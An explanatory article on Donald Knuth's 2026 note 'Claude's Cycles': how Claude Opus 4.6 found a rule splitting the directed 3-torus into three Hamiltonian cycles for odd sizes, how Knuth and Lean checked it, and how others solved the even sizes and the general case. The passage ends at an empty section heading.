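# Donald Knuth's "Claude's Cycles": the graph problem Claude Opus 4.6 solved in 2026, how the answer was checked and how it was received

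## The problem Knuth was trying to solve

In *Claude's Cycles*, a short note dated 28 February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that a language model had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerned closed routes through a family of networks. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, found a general rule for networks of odd size. Knuth then proved that the rule works, and within days other people working with AI models had settled the even sizes too.

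Knuth, an emeritus professor at Stanford University, created the typesetting system TeX and has spent most of his career on *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume reference work on algorithms. Its fourth volume covers combinatorial algorithms, which search or count very large collections of arrangements, and is too long for a single book. Knuth's *Recent News* page (2026) lists Volume 4A (883 pages, 2011), Volume 4B (714 pages, 2022) and the first third of Volume 4C, published in paperback in 2025.

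A later part of Volume 4C will cover routes that visit every point of a network. Knuth keeps the working draft online as *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (2025) and offers $2.56 for the first report of each error. He often puts unsolved questions in the answers to his exercises, and in the preface he asks anyone who can solve one to write to him. While writing about directed networks, he solved the smallest case of the problem in the note, and he asked for a generalisation as part of the answer to an exercise. The draft of 4 December 2025 already contains a related exercise, in which the reader has to find three closed routes that together use every link in a network of 64 points in a 4×4×4 grid.

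Knuth posted the note, an informal document he calls an "unpublication", on his Stanford site and kept revising it. The 2 March version has five pages and ends with the even sizes still open. By 6 March he had added a sixth page with postscripts and some "breaking news" about the even sizes, but the earlier sentence calling them open remained. The last known revision dates from 16 March. A reader who quotes the note on what remained unsolved therefore needs to check which version they have.

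### The digraph and the three cycles

A directed graph, or digraph, consists of points, called vertices, and one-way links between them, called arcs. Knuth's digraph comes in every size m. Each vertex is a triple ijk of whole numbers from 0 to m−1, so there are m³ vertices. Three arcs leave every vertex. One adds 1 to i, one adds 1 to j and one adds 1 to k, with m−1 wrapping round to 0. Knuth calls this step a "bump". When m = 3, arcs lead from 012 to 112 (bump i), 022 (bump j) and 010 (bump k, where the 2 wraps round). The digraph is like a cube of rooms, each with three one-way exits, where an exit through the far wall of the cube leads back in on the opposite side.

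A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. The name honours William Rowan Hamilton, who in the 1850s studied such routes on the dodecahedron, although Knuth traces the idea in his draft to much older sources, among them ninth-century knight's tours of the chessboard. Here is the start of a Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3, the first one in dictionary order:

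000 → 001 → 002 → 012 → 010 → 011 → 021 → 022 → 020 → 120 → …

The route covers the nine vertices with i = 0, crosses to i = 1, and gets back to 000 after 27 steps.

A Hamiltonian cycle uses m³ of the digraph's 3m³ arcs, one out of every vertex. Knuth wanted a general way to decompose the digraph into three Hamiltonian cycles, with every arc in exactly one of them, for every m above 2.

At m = 3 this means dividing 81 arcs among three cycles of 27 arcs each. The three cycles must leave each vertex by different arcs, which can be arranged in six ways, so with 27 vertices there are 6²⁷ possible assignments, or about 10²¹. At m = 4 there are 6⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁴⁹. Almost all of these assignments fail, because each cycle must also enter every vertex exactly once and must not close before it has visited them all. Knuth later found that exactly 4554 decompositions exist for m = 3.

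The obvious way to divide the arcs fails because it produces many short loops instead of three full cycles. It gives the first cycle all the arcs that bump i, the second all those that bump j, and the third all those that bump k. This uses every arc once, and each supposed cycle enters and leaves every vertex once. But when m = 3, the first route goes from 000 to 100, then to 200, then back to 000, visiting only three of the 27 vertices. The remaining vertices lie on loops of the same kind, one loop for each choice of j and k. Park (2026) points out in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* that, in general, each of the three supposed cycles is m² separate loops of length m.

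A rule that uses only the sum i+j+k (mod m) to choose which coordinate to increase cannot produce a long enough cycle. Every arc raises the sum by 1, so the rule repeats the same choices every m steps. Each run of m steps therefore shifts each coordinate by a fixed amount, and m such runs bring the route back to its start. No cycle can be longer than m², but the problem requires m³. A working rule has to take account of where the route is in the cube, and it has to do so for three routes at once, since changing one route's exit from a vertex takes an arc away from another.

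### The cases and theorems already in hand

The exception is m = 2, for which Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that no decomposition exists. The digraph then has 8 vertices and 24 arcs, and none of the 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible assignments works. Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers then found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. For m = 16, that means splitting 12,288 arcs into three cycles of 4096 arcs each. After this, Knuth thought it highly likely that decompositions exist for every m above 2.

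Such examples can only make a general result likely. A decomposition found by computer search is a table with one entry per vertex. The table for m = 16 doesn't show how to build one for m = 17, and it usually has no visible pattern. Park prints a decomposition for m = 4 as 64 three-digit words, each of which lists the coordinates that the three cycles bump at that vertex. The first four words are 210, 012, 120 and 021. There are also many solutions at each size, so the one a search finds at m = 5 need not resemble the one it finds at m = 7. A general answer requires an explicit rule, called a construction, that produces a decomposition at every size in some family, and a proof that the rule never fails.

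One natural way of extending the m = 3 cycle shown above to m = 5 fails. Knuth copied the cycle's choices, treating every value of i, j and the sum i+j+k strictly between 0 and m−1 as if it were 1. The resulting route closes after 75 steps instead of the required 125.

Mathematicians had studied digraphs of this type for decades as Cartesian products of directed cycles. A directed cycle of length m is a ring of m vertices with one-way arcs around it, and each step in a product of several rings advances one ring and leaves the others unchanged. Knuth's digraph is the product of three rings of length m. The corresponding question for undirected cycles, whose edges can be followed in either direction, has a complete answer. Anton Kotzig showed in 1973 that the product of two undirected cycles always splits into two Hamiltonian cycles, and later authors extended this to any number of undirected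 cycles of length at least 3.

With one-way edges, two rings may have no Hamiltonian cycle at all. The simplest example is rings of lengths 2 and 3. Kevin Keating proved that two rings of lengths m and n split into two Hamiltonian cycles exactly when there are positive whole numbers a and b such that a + b is the greatest common divisor of m and n, and ab and mn have no common factor greater than 1. When both rings have length m, a = 1 and b = m−1 always meet this condition. The two-dimensional version of Knuth's problem therefore had a positive answer at every size, including m = 2.

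Stephen Curran and David Witte proved in 1985 that a Hamiltonian cycle always exists for three or more rings. Their proof guarantees one of the three cycles Knuth needed, but not that the remaining arcs will form the other two.

The closest recent work is *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* by Darijani, Miraftab and Morris (2022, published in a journal in 2025). They studied Hamiltonian paths, which visit every vertex once but need not return to the start, and looked for two with no arc in common. Joseph Gallian had asked in 1985 whether two rings always allow this. Darijani and colleagues proved that two rings do, as do four or more, but they could settle only some of the cases with three.

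Knuth's digraph is among the cases they settled. Their theorem covers any three rings if the product of two of them has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is always true when those two have equal length. So by 2022 it followed that his digraph contains two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths at every size. This is much weaker than a decomposition, because the two paths use only 2m³−2 of the 3m³ arcs and may not close up into cycles, and the theorem gives no control over the remaining m³+2 arcs.

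Knuth had missed this paper. Keston Aquino-Michaels, who took up the problem after the note appeared, pointed it out, and Knuth added the reference in the 6 March revision, noting that it does not solve the decomposition problem. The path question with three rings stayed partly open for a few weeks longer than Knuth's question did. In May, Park (2026) proved the remaining cases in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs*.

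The decomposition problem seems to have been open. Knuth had overlooked one relevant paper and could have overlooked another, but Park's earlier paper, on the 3-torus, provides the best independent evidence, and it is fairly convincing. Park was already working on the same decomposition when Knuth's note came out, reviewed much the same literature, and also concluded that the existing theorems did not cover the case of three rings. The problem was not a famous conjecture, though, and the several weeks Knuth mentions are only the time he spent on it himself. It was a natural next question in a field where the neighbouring questions had mostly been answered by the 1980s, and the evidence from small sizes strongly suggested that the answer was yes.

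### Knuth and ChatGPT in 2023

Knuth had already recorded his opinion of generative AI in a write-up of an experiment with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT (Knuth 2023). He thought up twenty questions for it while cycling home from the university. A graduate student put them to a version weaker than GPT-4, and on 7 April Knuth sent the answers, with his comments, to the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram.

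The questions ranged from where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July to a request for a sonnet that is also a haiku. Knuth wanted to see what form the answers would take, and did not need the answers themselves.

Knuth found ChatGPT's answers "extremely impressive", sometimes astonishingly so, and rated the prose above 99% of what people write, but some of the answers contained factual errors. Asked how many chapters there are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, ChatGPT gave 51 and an epilogue, divided into three named parts. The book has 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth was struck by how credible the confident tone made this invention. ChatGPT also made a mistake in mathematics close to his own work. It claimed that Mathematica returns 0 for the binomial coefficient with −1 in both places, and that 0 is wrong. In fact 0 is right, and Mathematica returns 1. Knuth attributed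 the answer about the ugliest algorithm to a "surface-only understanding of buzzwords".

Knuth decided to leave such research to others and to spend his own time on ideas that were "authentic and trustworthy". He told Wolfram that the topic was too important to ignore completely, but that it was "emphatically not for me". He was still willing to be impressed by the technology. In early May Wolfram passed one of Knuth's programming questions to GPT-4, and Knuth thought the reply was the best one possible.

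None of the twenty questions required new mathematics, so Knuth could have learned little from the experiment about whether a model would ever be useful on a problem like the one in his draft. Stappers, not Knuth, posed that problem to a model in February 2026.

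## How Claude Opus 4.6 found a rule for odd sizes

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026), and Knuth heard of the result on 27 February. Anthropic has since released four newer versions of Opus, most recently Opus 5.5 in September.

### The session

Stappers ran the session. He had worked on Knuth's exercises before. *User:Filip Stappers*, his profile on the wiki of an online encyclopedia of number sequences, mentions sequences he found while working on a different exercise. He gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words, which contain no hint about method and no suggestion that odd sizes might be easier.

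Stappers also told Claude to update a file called plan.md after every run of a test program, before doing anything else. Claude numbered its programs, and each round of work was called an "exploration". Claude succeeded after 31 of them. Knuth's account quotes Claude's summaries and describes about half of the explorations individually.

The instruction implies that Claude could write programs, run them and edit files, but Knuth doesn't name the software that let it do so, or give the settings or the cost. At launch Anthropic offered four levels of effort, with "high" as the default, and a feature that lets the model decide when to reason at length before answering. It charged $5 per million tokens (short chunks of text) read and $25 per million written. An hour's work might not have cost much at those prices, but the bill can't be calculated without a token count.

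### Formulas, brute force and serpentines

Claude began by restating the problem as choosing an order for the three directions at each vertex. It wrote each order as a three-digit word, in which 0 means bump i, 1 means bump j and 2 means bump k. The word 210 sends the first cycle along k, the second along j and the third along i. Any choice of words uses every arc exactly once, so Claude only had to check whether each of the three routes was a Hamiltonian cycle.

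Claude first tried to get the words from a formula. It allowed only 012, 120 and 201, which are rotations of the same word, so that one function of i, j and k could pick among them. It tested linear functions and some quadratic ones, and none worked. The rule it eventually found also uses 210 and 102, which this restriction had excluded.

Exploration 2 was a brute-force search at m = 3 that tried words vertex by vertex and backed up whenever it hit a dead end. It was too slow because there were 6²⁷ possible assignments.

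In exploration 3 Claude dropped to two dimensions and found what it called a serpentine. The route bumps i for m−1 steps, bumps j once, and repeats this m times. For m = 3 it runs:

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00

The remaining arcs form a second Hamiltonian cycle, so the serpentine solves the two-dimensional problem. Keating's theorem had already covered that case, but Knuth was impressed that Claude recognised the algebraic structure of the digraph and wrote the pattern symbolically for general m.

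In exploration 4, Claude extended the serpentine to three dimensions by bumping k instead of j at every m-th turn. Knuth corrected a slip in Claude's formula and identified the pattern as a classical one, the modular m-ary Gray code, from his own Volume 4A. It is a Hamiltonian cycle at every size, but the remaining arcs, two out of every vertex, would have to form the other two cycles. Claude examined these arcs in explorations 4 and 5 and found some cycles, but none that completed a decomposition.

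### Sorting the vertices into layers

After several more attempts, Claude introduced the idea behind the final rule in exploration 15. It sorted the vertices by s = (i+j+k) mod m into m layers, which it called "fibers". Every bump raises the sum by 1, so every arc leads from one layer to the next. Within a layer, i and j are enough to identify a vertex, because s then fixes k. The route can therefore be followed on a two-dimensional grid with coordinates (i, j), where bumping i or j moves it one place and bumping k leaves it where it is.

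This makes the problem much smaller. A route returns to its starting layer every m steps, so it is Hamiltonian exactly when it visits all m² vertices of that layer before repeating any. Park independently built a proof on the same observation, which is probably the natural way to approach the problem.

Claude didn't immediately get a rule from the layered description. Choosing the word from s alone fails, since such a route can't be longer than m². A random search found decompositions at m = 3 but no general pattern. In exploration 18, Claude turned the layered description into a program and ran another backtracking search at m = 3. It took a tenth of a second and 10,932 search steps, whereas the brute-force search in exploration 2 had been hopeless.

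In the solution it found, every vertex in layer 0 had the same word. In exploration 20, Claude found a similar solution at m = 4 by simulated annealing, a random search that makes small changes and at first sometimes accepts worse ones to avoid getting stuck. In exploration 21, Claude combined this with the earlier pattern, using one word throughout layer 0 and a version of the two-dimensional serpentine in all the other layers. The results looked promising only when m was odd, which was the first sign in Knuth's account that odd and even sizes behave differently.

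Claude then ran a series of larger annealing experiments, which made no progress. After exploration 25, it concluded that annealing could find solutions but not a general construction, and ended its summary with "Need pure math."

### A near miss and the final step

Claude then set the layers aside. In exploration 27 it took the three-dimensional serpentine as the first cycle and made the other two by rotating the roles of the coordinates i, j and k. This rotation leaves the digraph unchanged, so the other two cycles must also be Hamiltonian, and Claude's tests for m = 3 to 9 agreed. The only remaining question was whether any two of the cycles shared an arc.

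The three cycles conflicted at only 3(m−1) vertices, which is 24 out of 729 for m = 9. All of these conflicts are in the layer s = m−1, the only layer where the serpentine turns. In every other layer, the serpentine bumps i and its copies bump j and k, so they can't conflict. In the layer s = m−1, they conflict wherever one of the coordinates is 0.

The conflicts could not be repaired within this scheme. In exploration 29, Claude ruled out a range of plausible fixes, including every change to the choices in that one layer that kept the three cycles as rotated copies of each other. Claude concluded that it had to give up the symmetry, and the rule it later found doesn't have it.

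In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that annealing had produced in exploration 20. In each layer, the choice of word depended on only one coordinate, which was j when s = 0 and i when s = 1 or 2. Knuth doesn't say which size this solution was for, but the three layers suggest m = 3, where s can only be 0, 1 or 2. At that size, layer 1 is the only layer between the first and the last. A rule for larger m can treat all the layers in between alike, as the program in exploration 31 does. Claude ran the program for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and every decomposition was correct.

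### The rule

The whole rule fits in six lines. At a vertex ijk, the value of s determines the layer, and the test for that layer determines which coordinate each cycle bumps. The table follows Knuth's simplified version of Claude's program.

| Layer | Test | First cycle bumps | Second cycle bumps | Third cycle bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | k | j | i |
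| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i ≠ m−1 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | i ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

Each line contains i, j and k once, so the three cycles never share an arc. The value of k enters only through s.

Here are the first nine steps of the first cycle for m = 3, starting from 022. The coordinates of 022 add up to 4, so s = 4 mod 3 = 1, which is an in-between layer. Since i is not 2, the cycle bumps j, which wraps round from 2 to 0.

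| Vertex | s | Test | Bump | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 1 | i ≠ 2 | j | 002 |
| 002 | 2 | i = 0 | k | 000 |
| 000 | 0 | j ≠ 2 | k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | i ≠ 2 | j | 011 |
| 011 | 2 | i = 0 | k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | j ≠ 2 | k | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | i ≠ 2 | j | 020 |
| 020 | 2 | i = 0 | k | 021 |
| 021 | 0 | j = 2 | i | 121 |

By then the route has visited all nine vertices with i = 0, and it moves on to i = 1. It covers the nine vertices there, then the nine with i = 2, and returns to 022 after 27 steps.

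The other two cycles leave 022 by the other two arcs. The second begins 022 → 122 → 120 → 100 → 200, so it changes i long before it has visited every vertex with i = 0. The third begins 022 → 020 → 120 → 121 → 122.

The 2 and 6 March versions of Knuth's text misprint the rule for the second cycle, giving m+1 instead of m−1 as the upper limit for the in-between layers. The 16 March version corrects this. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) cites a later revision, dated 14 April.

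### Interruptions and the even sizes

Claude reached exploration 31 about an hour after the session began. It sometimes stopped on random errors, and Stappers had to restart it, losing some of the earlier search results. Claude also kept neglecting the log, despite an instruction that allowed no exceptions, so Stappers had to remind it after every two or three test programs.

Claude did not find a rule for even sizes. In exploration 24 it had reported decompositions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but it saw no way to generalise them. After Claude found the rule for odd sizes, Stappers asked it to continue with the even ones. It got stuck, and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Stappers found this "very weird" and ended the search. Knuth does not explain the breakdown.

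The odd-size rule can't simply be reused for even sizes. At m = 4 the first cycle enters the vertices with i = 0 at 032, visits eight of the sixteen, and leaves from 031 for 131. Under the rule, it can enter only at 032, so it never reaches the other eight. There is also a more general obstacle. One natural method starts from the obvious division, in which each cycle always bumps the same coordinate. It then exchanges arcs between two cycles at a time, so that each cycle still enters and leaves every vertex once. Five exchanges are enough to produce a decomposition at odd sizes, but Park proved that no number of them will do so at even sizes.

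On 2 March Stappers had Claude Opus 4.6 work on the even sizes again for about four hours, and it made some progress. For much of the session Claude searched by simulated annealing and backtracking. Stappers then suggested CP-SAT, a solver in Google's free OR-Tools package that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. These can include the condition that the chosen arcs form a single circuit. CP-SAT found solutions within seconds. The final program builds part of a layered construction, similar to the one for odd sizes, and then searches for a way to complete it.

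Stappers noticed that Claude spent the last part of the session mostly on speeding up the search instead of looking for the general construction Knuth had asked for. In the first session, Claude had recognised this problem on its own at exploration 25 and changed its approach.

### Who did what

The mathematical ideas in the first session seem to have been Claude's. It restated the problem, chose what to try, introduced the layers, and found the pattern in its own earlier solution that led to the rule. Knuth says that Stappers gave "guidance/coaching", but his only example is the instruction about the log, and the other help he describes was restarts and reminders. He doesn't reproduce the full exchange, so Stappers could have given a passing hint. The only technical suggestion on record, the CP-SAT solver, came in the later session on even sizes and didn't lead to a rule there.

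Stappers's contribution was probably more than clerical. The decisive step in exploration 30 depended on a solution from exploration 20, and restarts had already destroyed other results in that session. Knuth doesn't say whether Claude recovered the solution from the log, a saved program or its working memory. Still, insisting on written records was sensible, because Claude kept stopping and didn't reliably keep them on its own. Stappers also decided when to continue and when to give up.

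*Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026), a short blog post, uses this session to describe Claude as a fast and creative collaborator that "needs hand-holding", which is a fair description of that hour. The post also claims that Stappers gave Claude his data for sizes up to 16, which would make the achievement smaller. Knuth reports only that Stappers had found those solutions. Claude probably didn't have them, because the log shows that it spent part of the session searching for decompositions at m = 4, 6 and 8, which Stappers had already solved.

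Claude's own work on the odd sizes ended with a program that passed five tests, but no proof that the rule would work at larger sizes.

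## How the answer was proved, checked and completed

Stappers ran Claude's program for all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101 and got a correct decomposition each time. The largest of these digraphs has 1,030,301 vertices. Stappers concluded that the problem was solved for odd m and told Knuth, who found this reasonable but still wanted a proof.

The tests were strong evidence because the rule is simple. It depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m−1 or something in between, so hardly any local situations occur in a large digraph but not in a small one. A failure at some larger size would need an arithmetical cause. Suppose a route moved 103 places along a row of m vertices each time it returned to that row. It would visit the whole row whenever m and 103 have no common factor, so it would pass every test up to 101 and fail at 103. A six-line rule is unlikely to contain such a large number,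 but smaller numbers can cause the same problem. Knuth later found 16 cycles for m = 3 that extend correctly to m = 5 but fail at m = 7.

### Knuth's proof for odd sizes

The first cycle changes i only at vertices where s = 0 and j = m−1. For a given i, these conditions also fix k, so each block of m² vertices with the same i has exactly one exit. That exit leads to the next block, so each block also has exactly one entrance. Knuth therefore only had to show that the route visits all m² vertices of a block between the entrance and the exit.

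The route passes through layer s = 0 once every m steps. Between one such visit and the next, within a block, it makes the following moves:

| Block | Bumps in m steps | Net change in j | Net change in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | j m−2 times, k twice | −2 | +2 |
| 0 < i < m−1 | j m−1 times, k once | −1 | +1 |
| i = m−1 | j once, k m−1 times | +1 | −1 |

In the block i = 0, the route enters at 0(m−1)2 and first reaches layer 0 with k = 3, and k then rises by 2 at each visit. If m is odd, k goes through 3, 5, and so on up to m−2, wraps round to 0, and continues through the even values to m−1 and finally 1, which is the exit. For m = 5 the sequence is 3, 0, 2, 4, 1. Every value of k therefore occurs once in layer 0. The same holds in the other layers, where k also rises by 2 between visits, so the route covers all m² vertices of the block.

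If m is even, k takes only odd values in layer 0. It reaches the exit value, 1, after m/2 visits, when half the block is still unvisited.

In the other blocks, j and k change by 1 at a time, so they take every value whether m is odd or even. The route returns from the last block to 0(m−1)2, which closes the cycle.

Knuth lists the order in which the second and third cycles visit layer 0 and leaves most of the checking to the reader. In the second cycle, i drops by 2 between visits, and after m visits i is back at 0 and j is one higher. The third cycle keeps j fixed for m consecutive visits and then moves to j−2. Both patterns cover the whole layer only when m is odd.

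Knuth's argument is short and easy to follow, but it gives full details for only one of the three cycles. The misprint in the early versions was in the outline for the second cycle, so an independent check was useful.

### The Lean checks

On 4 March Kim Morrison posted a version of Knuth's proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can verify every step. Knuth heard about it from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and was glad, because he had been getting "more errorprone lately". Morrison formalised the proof that Claude's construction is correct, so this check covers only the odd sizes.

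A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people still have to make sure the statement means what they intended. The entry on Knuth's note in Formal Conjectures, a collection of Lean statements from Google DeepMind, shows what this involves. It is separate from Morrison's work and states the result without Claude's rule.

The entry defines a directed Hamiltonian cycle as a permutation of the vertices, which gives every vertex one successor and one predecessor. The permutation must follow the arcs, form a single cycle and leave no vertex in place. A decomposition consists of three such permutations, with every arc in exactly one of them. If the definition left out the single-cycle condition, the obvious division into short loops would count as a solution, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem than the one intended.

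Mikito Iwamasa seems to have produced a second formalisation of the odd case in mid-March, using Claude Opus 4.6 and a toolkit called lean4-skills, according to the blog AI Beat (2026). Claude wrote the theorems and lemmas, and when Lean rejected a step, repair agents worked on the errors one at a time. This account needs some caution because the post has mistakes elsewhere. It describes the final rule as the Gray code, which Claude had tried and abandoned, and it treats the even sizes as still open. If the account is right, the same model found the rule and later wrote a formal proof of it. That would not weaken the check, since Lean verifies the steps whoever writes them.

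### 760 rules of the same kind

Knuth also wanted to know how special Claude's rule was. He called a decomposition "Claude-like" if its rule depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or neither. When m = 3, the only value in between is 1, so this information identifies every vertex. Every decomposition for m = 3 therefore extends to larger sizes in exactly one Claude-like way, by treating all the in-between values as 1.

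As in Claude's own rule, the three cycles never share an arc, so the extension works for all odd m exactly when each cycle does. This let Knuth count the valid rules by studying the smallest digraph:

| For m = 3 | Total | Extend to all odd m |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 | 996 |
| Decompositions into three of them | 4,554 | 760 |

Of the 11,502 cycles, 1,012 extend correctly to m = 5, and 996 of those also extend to m = 7. Knuth states that these 996 work for every odd m but doesn't print the argument. He then found the decompositions by solving an exact cover problem, choosing cycles that together use every arc once.

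About one decomposition in six therefore leads to a general rule. Anyone who had guessed the form of the rule could have extended all 4,554 decompositions by computer and tested them at m = 5 and m = 7. Exactly 760 would have passed, and all of them are correct, so the difficult part of Claude's discovery was seeing that a rule of this form might work. Knuth looked at several of the other correct rules and found none that he thought nicer than Claude's.

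Maximilian Reitbauer, who also goes by the name Exocija, soon found one that is simpler to compute:

| Layer | Test | First cycle bumps | Second cycle bumps | Third cycle bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | i | k | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | none | i | j | k |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | j ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

This rule does not depend on i. In all but two of the layers, each cycle increments its own coordinate, as in the obvious division. The rule is number 369 on Knuth's list of 760, and Knuth remarked that he would have found it himself if he had gone through the list carefully. Reitbauer told Knuth on 6 March that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

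The proof in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* follows each cycle from one visit to layer 0 to the next. In suitable coordinates, the first and third cycles behave like a two-digit counter, in which one digit goes through all its values and the other changes by 1 whenever the first wraps round. Such a counter reaches every combination at any size. In the second cycle, j falls by 2 between visits, and i rises by 2 in total each time j goes through all its values. Steps of 2 reach every value only if m is odd, so the second cycle is the only reason the rule fails at even sizes.

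### Why even sizes are harder

Claude's rule, Reitbauer's rule and the one Park constructed for odd sizes all use a step of 2. Steps of 2 around a ring reach every position if the ring's length is odd, but only every other position if it is even. At even sizes, two of the three cycles in Park's odd construction are still Hamiltonian, but the third splits into m+2 separate cycles, or six when m = 4.

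Replacing the step is not simple because of the parity obstacle that Park proved for the method of exchanging arcs. The proof uses the sign of a permutation, which is +1 or −1. A single cycle has sign −1 if its length is even and +1 if its length is odd, and a permutation made up of several separate cycles has the product of their signs.

When m = 4, a Hamiltonian cycle has length 64 and sign −1, so the signs of three of them multiply to −1. In the obvious division, each of the three routes consists of 16 loops of length 4. Each route therefore has sign +1, and the product is +1. Exchanging arcs between two routes never changes the product, so no series of exchanges can turn this division into three Hamiltonian cycles. The same holds for every even m. When m is odd, all these signs are +1 and this obstacle does not arise.

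The obstacle rules out one method. An answer may still exist, but a rule for even sizes has to be built another way. Park's even construction keeps the obvious division in every layer except the lowest three. Most of the complication is in layer 0, where the rule changes along a few lines of vertices and at some isolated points.

Park's first version works when m leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 6. When the remainder is 4, one of the cycles remains in three separate strands, so Park had to add another line of exceptions. The smallest size, m = 4, needs its own table.

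### The solutions for even sizes

Another AI model produced the first general construction for even sizes. On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, sent him a program generated by OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-codex. It produces decompositions for even m from 8 upwards, and Stappers's earlier searches had covered m = 4 and 6. Ho tested the program for every even m from 8 to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. At m = 2000 the digraph has 8 billion vertices. These tests went much further than those of Claude's rule, but the construction was far more complicated, and Ho thought it would be much messier to prove by hand.

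Ho then asked GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released, to prove rigorously that the program always yields three cycles of length m³, to give some insight into why, and to look for simpler constructions. He also gave it a link to Knuth's note. GPT-5.4 Pro produced a 14-page paper with a complete proof, and Ho told Knuth that he had not needed to edit the paper. A model had written both the construction and the proof, whereas for the odd sizes Claude found the rule and Knuth proved it.

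Knuth called the paper "apparently flawless", which doesn't necessarily mean that he checked every line, and he mentions no Lean version of it. The even case doesn't depend on that paper, because Park's paper on three dimensions gives a written proof for every m from 3 upwards, odd and even. Park also formalised the construction in Lean 4. Park's answer is therefore the more thoroughly checked one for even sizes, and it independently confirms that decompositions exist for all the odd sizes.

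Keston Aquino-Michaels found a simpler answer than Ho's by working with two AI agents, one using GPT and the other Claude, which shared their data. They found another decomposition for odd sizes and one for even sizes that Knuth called elegant and considerably simpler than the program from GPT-5.3-codex. Claude therefore contributed to an answer for even sizes, together with GPT and Aquino-Michaels.

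Aquino-Michaels described the work in a 20-page paper, *Completing Claude's Cycles*, and in its subtitle called the method "multi-agent structured exploration". The idea was to combine two models with complementary skills. Knuth thought the best part of the paper was its careful analysis of how the joint work went, and he expected it might affect how people tackle new problems.

Reitbauer had also combined GPT with Claude, manually copying text between them. Two successes with the same pairing suggest that combining the models helps, but Knuth reports no comparison with either model working alone, and Ho got his construction and proof using only OpenAI's models.

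The even sizes were settled by 6 March, although the main text of Knuth's note (16 March revision) and the Formal Conjectures entry still list them as open.

### More than three dimensions

The problem extends to any number of rings. With d rings of length m, each vertex has d outgoing arcs, and the task is to divide all the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Park worked on higher dimensions during the spring.

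In April, Park (2026) proved in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* that five rings always have such a decomposition when m is odd. One general argument covers m ≥ 5. For m = 3, Park printed an explicit cycle of 81 points, from which the rest follows by symmetry. A separate Lean 4 formalisation verifies the final theorem and the finite tables. Park said that even m needs a different table or mechanism with five rings, but did not claim that a decomposition is impossible.

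In May, Park (2026) proved the result for seven rings, again only for odd sizes, in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates*. The general construction starts at m = 7, and Park showed that the method cannot work for m = 3 or 5. For those two sizes, the proof uses large tables, which Lean 4 checked along with the rest of the proof.

Park then settled the question for all dimensions at once. The current version of *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori*, dated 17 September 2026, proves that the directed torus formed from d rings of length m always splits into d Hamiltonian cycles when m is at least 3 and d is at least 2. Knuth's question is the case d = 3.

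The general proof also clarifies the difference between odd and even sizes. Park starts with a single ring, in which d parallel arcs join each vertex to the next, and adds one coordinate at a time. Each new coordinate turns some existing arcs into arcs in the new direction. A cycle stays in one piece exactly when the number of new-direction arcs in one full circuit has no factor in common with m.

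For odd m, Park can always choose the arcs so that this number differs from a multiple of m by 1 or 2. Such a number never shares a factor with an odd m, so every step preserves every cycle. For even m, the number must be odd for every cycle, which is sometimes impossible because the total number of chosen arcs has the wrong parity.

The difficulty does not arise when the number of rings is even. For odd numbers of rings, seven or more, Park lets one of the routes consist of two cycles until all the coordinates are in place, then joins the two cycles by rearranging arcs among three of the routes. Three and five rings still need separate constructions at even sizes.

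## What Knuth's endorsement shows, and how others read it

Knuth opened his note with "Shock! Shock!" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He called the result a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving, and described Claude's plan of attack as "quite admirable". He ended the main text with "Hats off to Claude!" and guessed that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, would be proud of the association with his name.

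Knuth's praise is warm, but it concerns one piece of work. He doesn't predict how Claude would do on another problem, and he puts off his promised change of opinion until "one of these days". He also asked readers to stop writing to him about the subject, explaining that he had to get back to his book, whose stories he was much more qualified to write than stories about large language models. On 16 March he changed "more qualified" to "better qualified" but kept the disclaimer.

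Whether the rule is correct does not depend on Knuth's opinion of Claude. As Collas (2026) writes in an essay on mathematics and AI, "a proof answers to no one's permission". Knuth's testimony is useful for things a proof doesn't show, such as how hard the problem was and where the ideas came from. Anyone who cites the note as evidence that AI can do research relies on three claims: an expert had tried an open problem without success, Claude took the decisive step, and Knuth is a competent witness who had no prior enthusiasm for AI.

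### How hard the problem was

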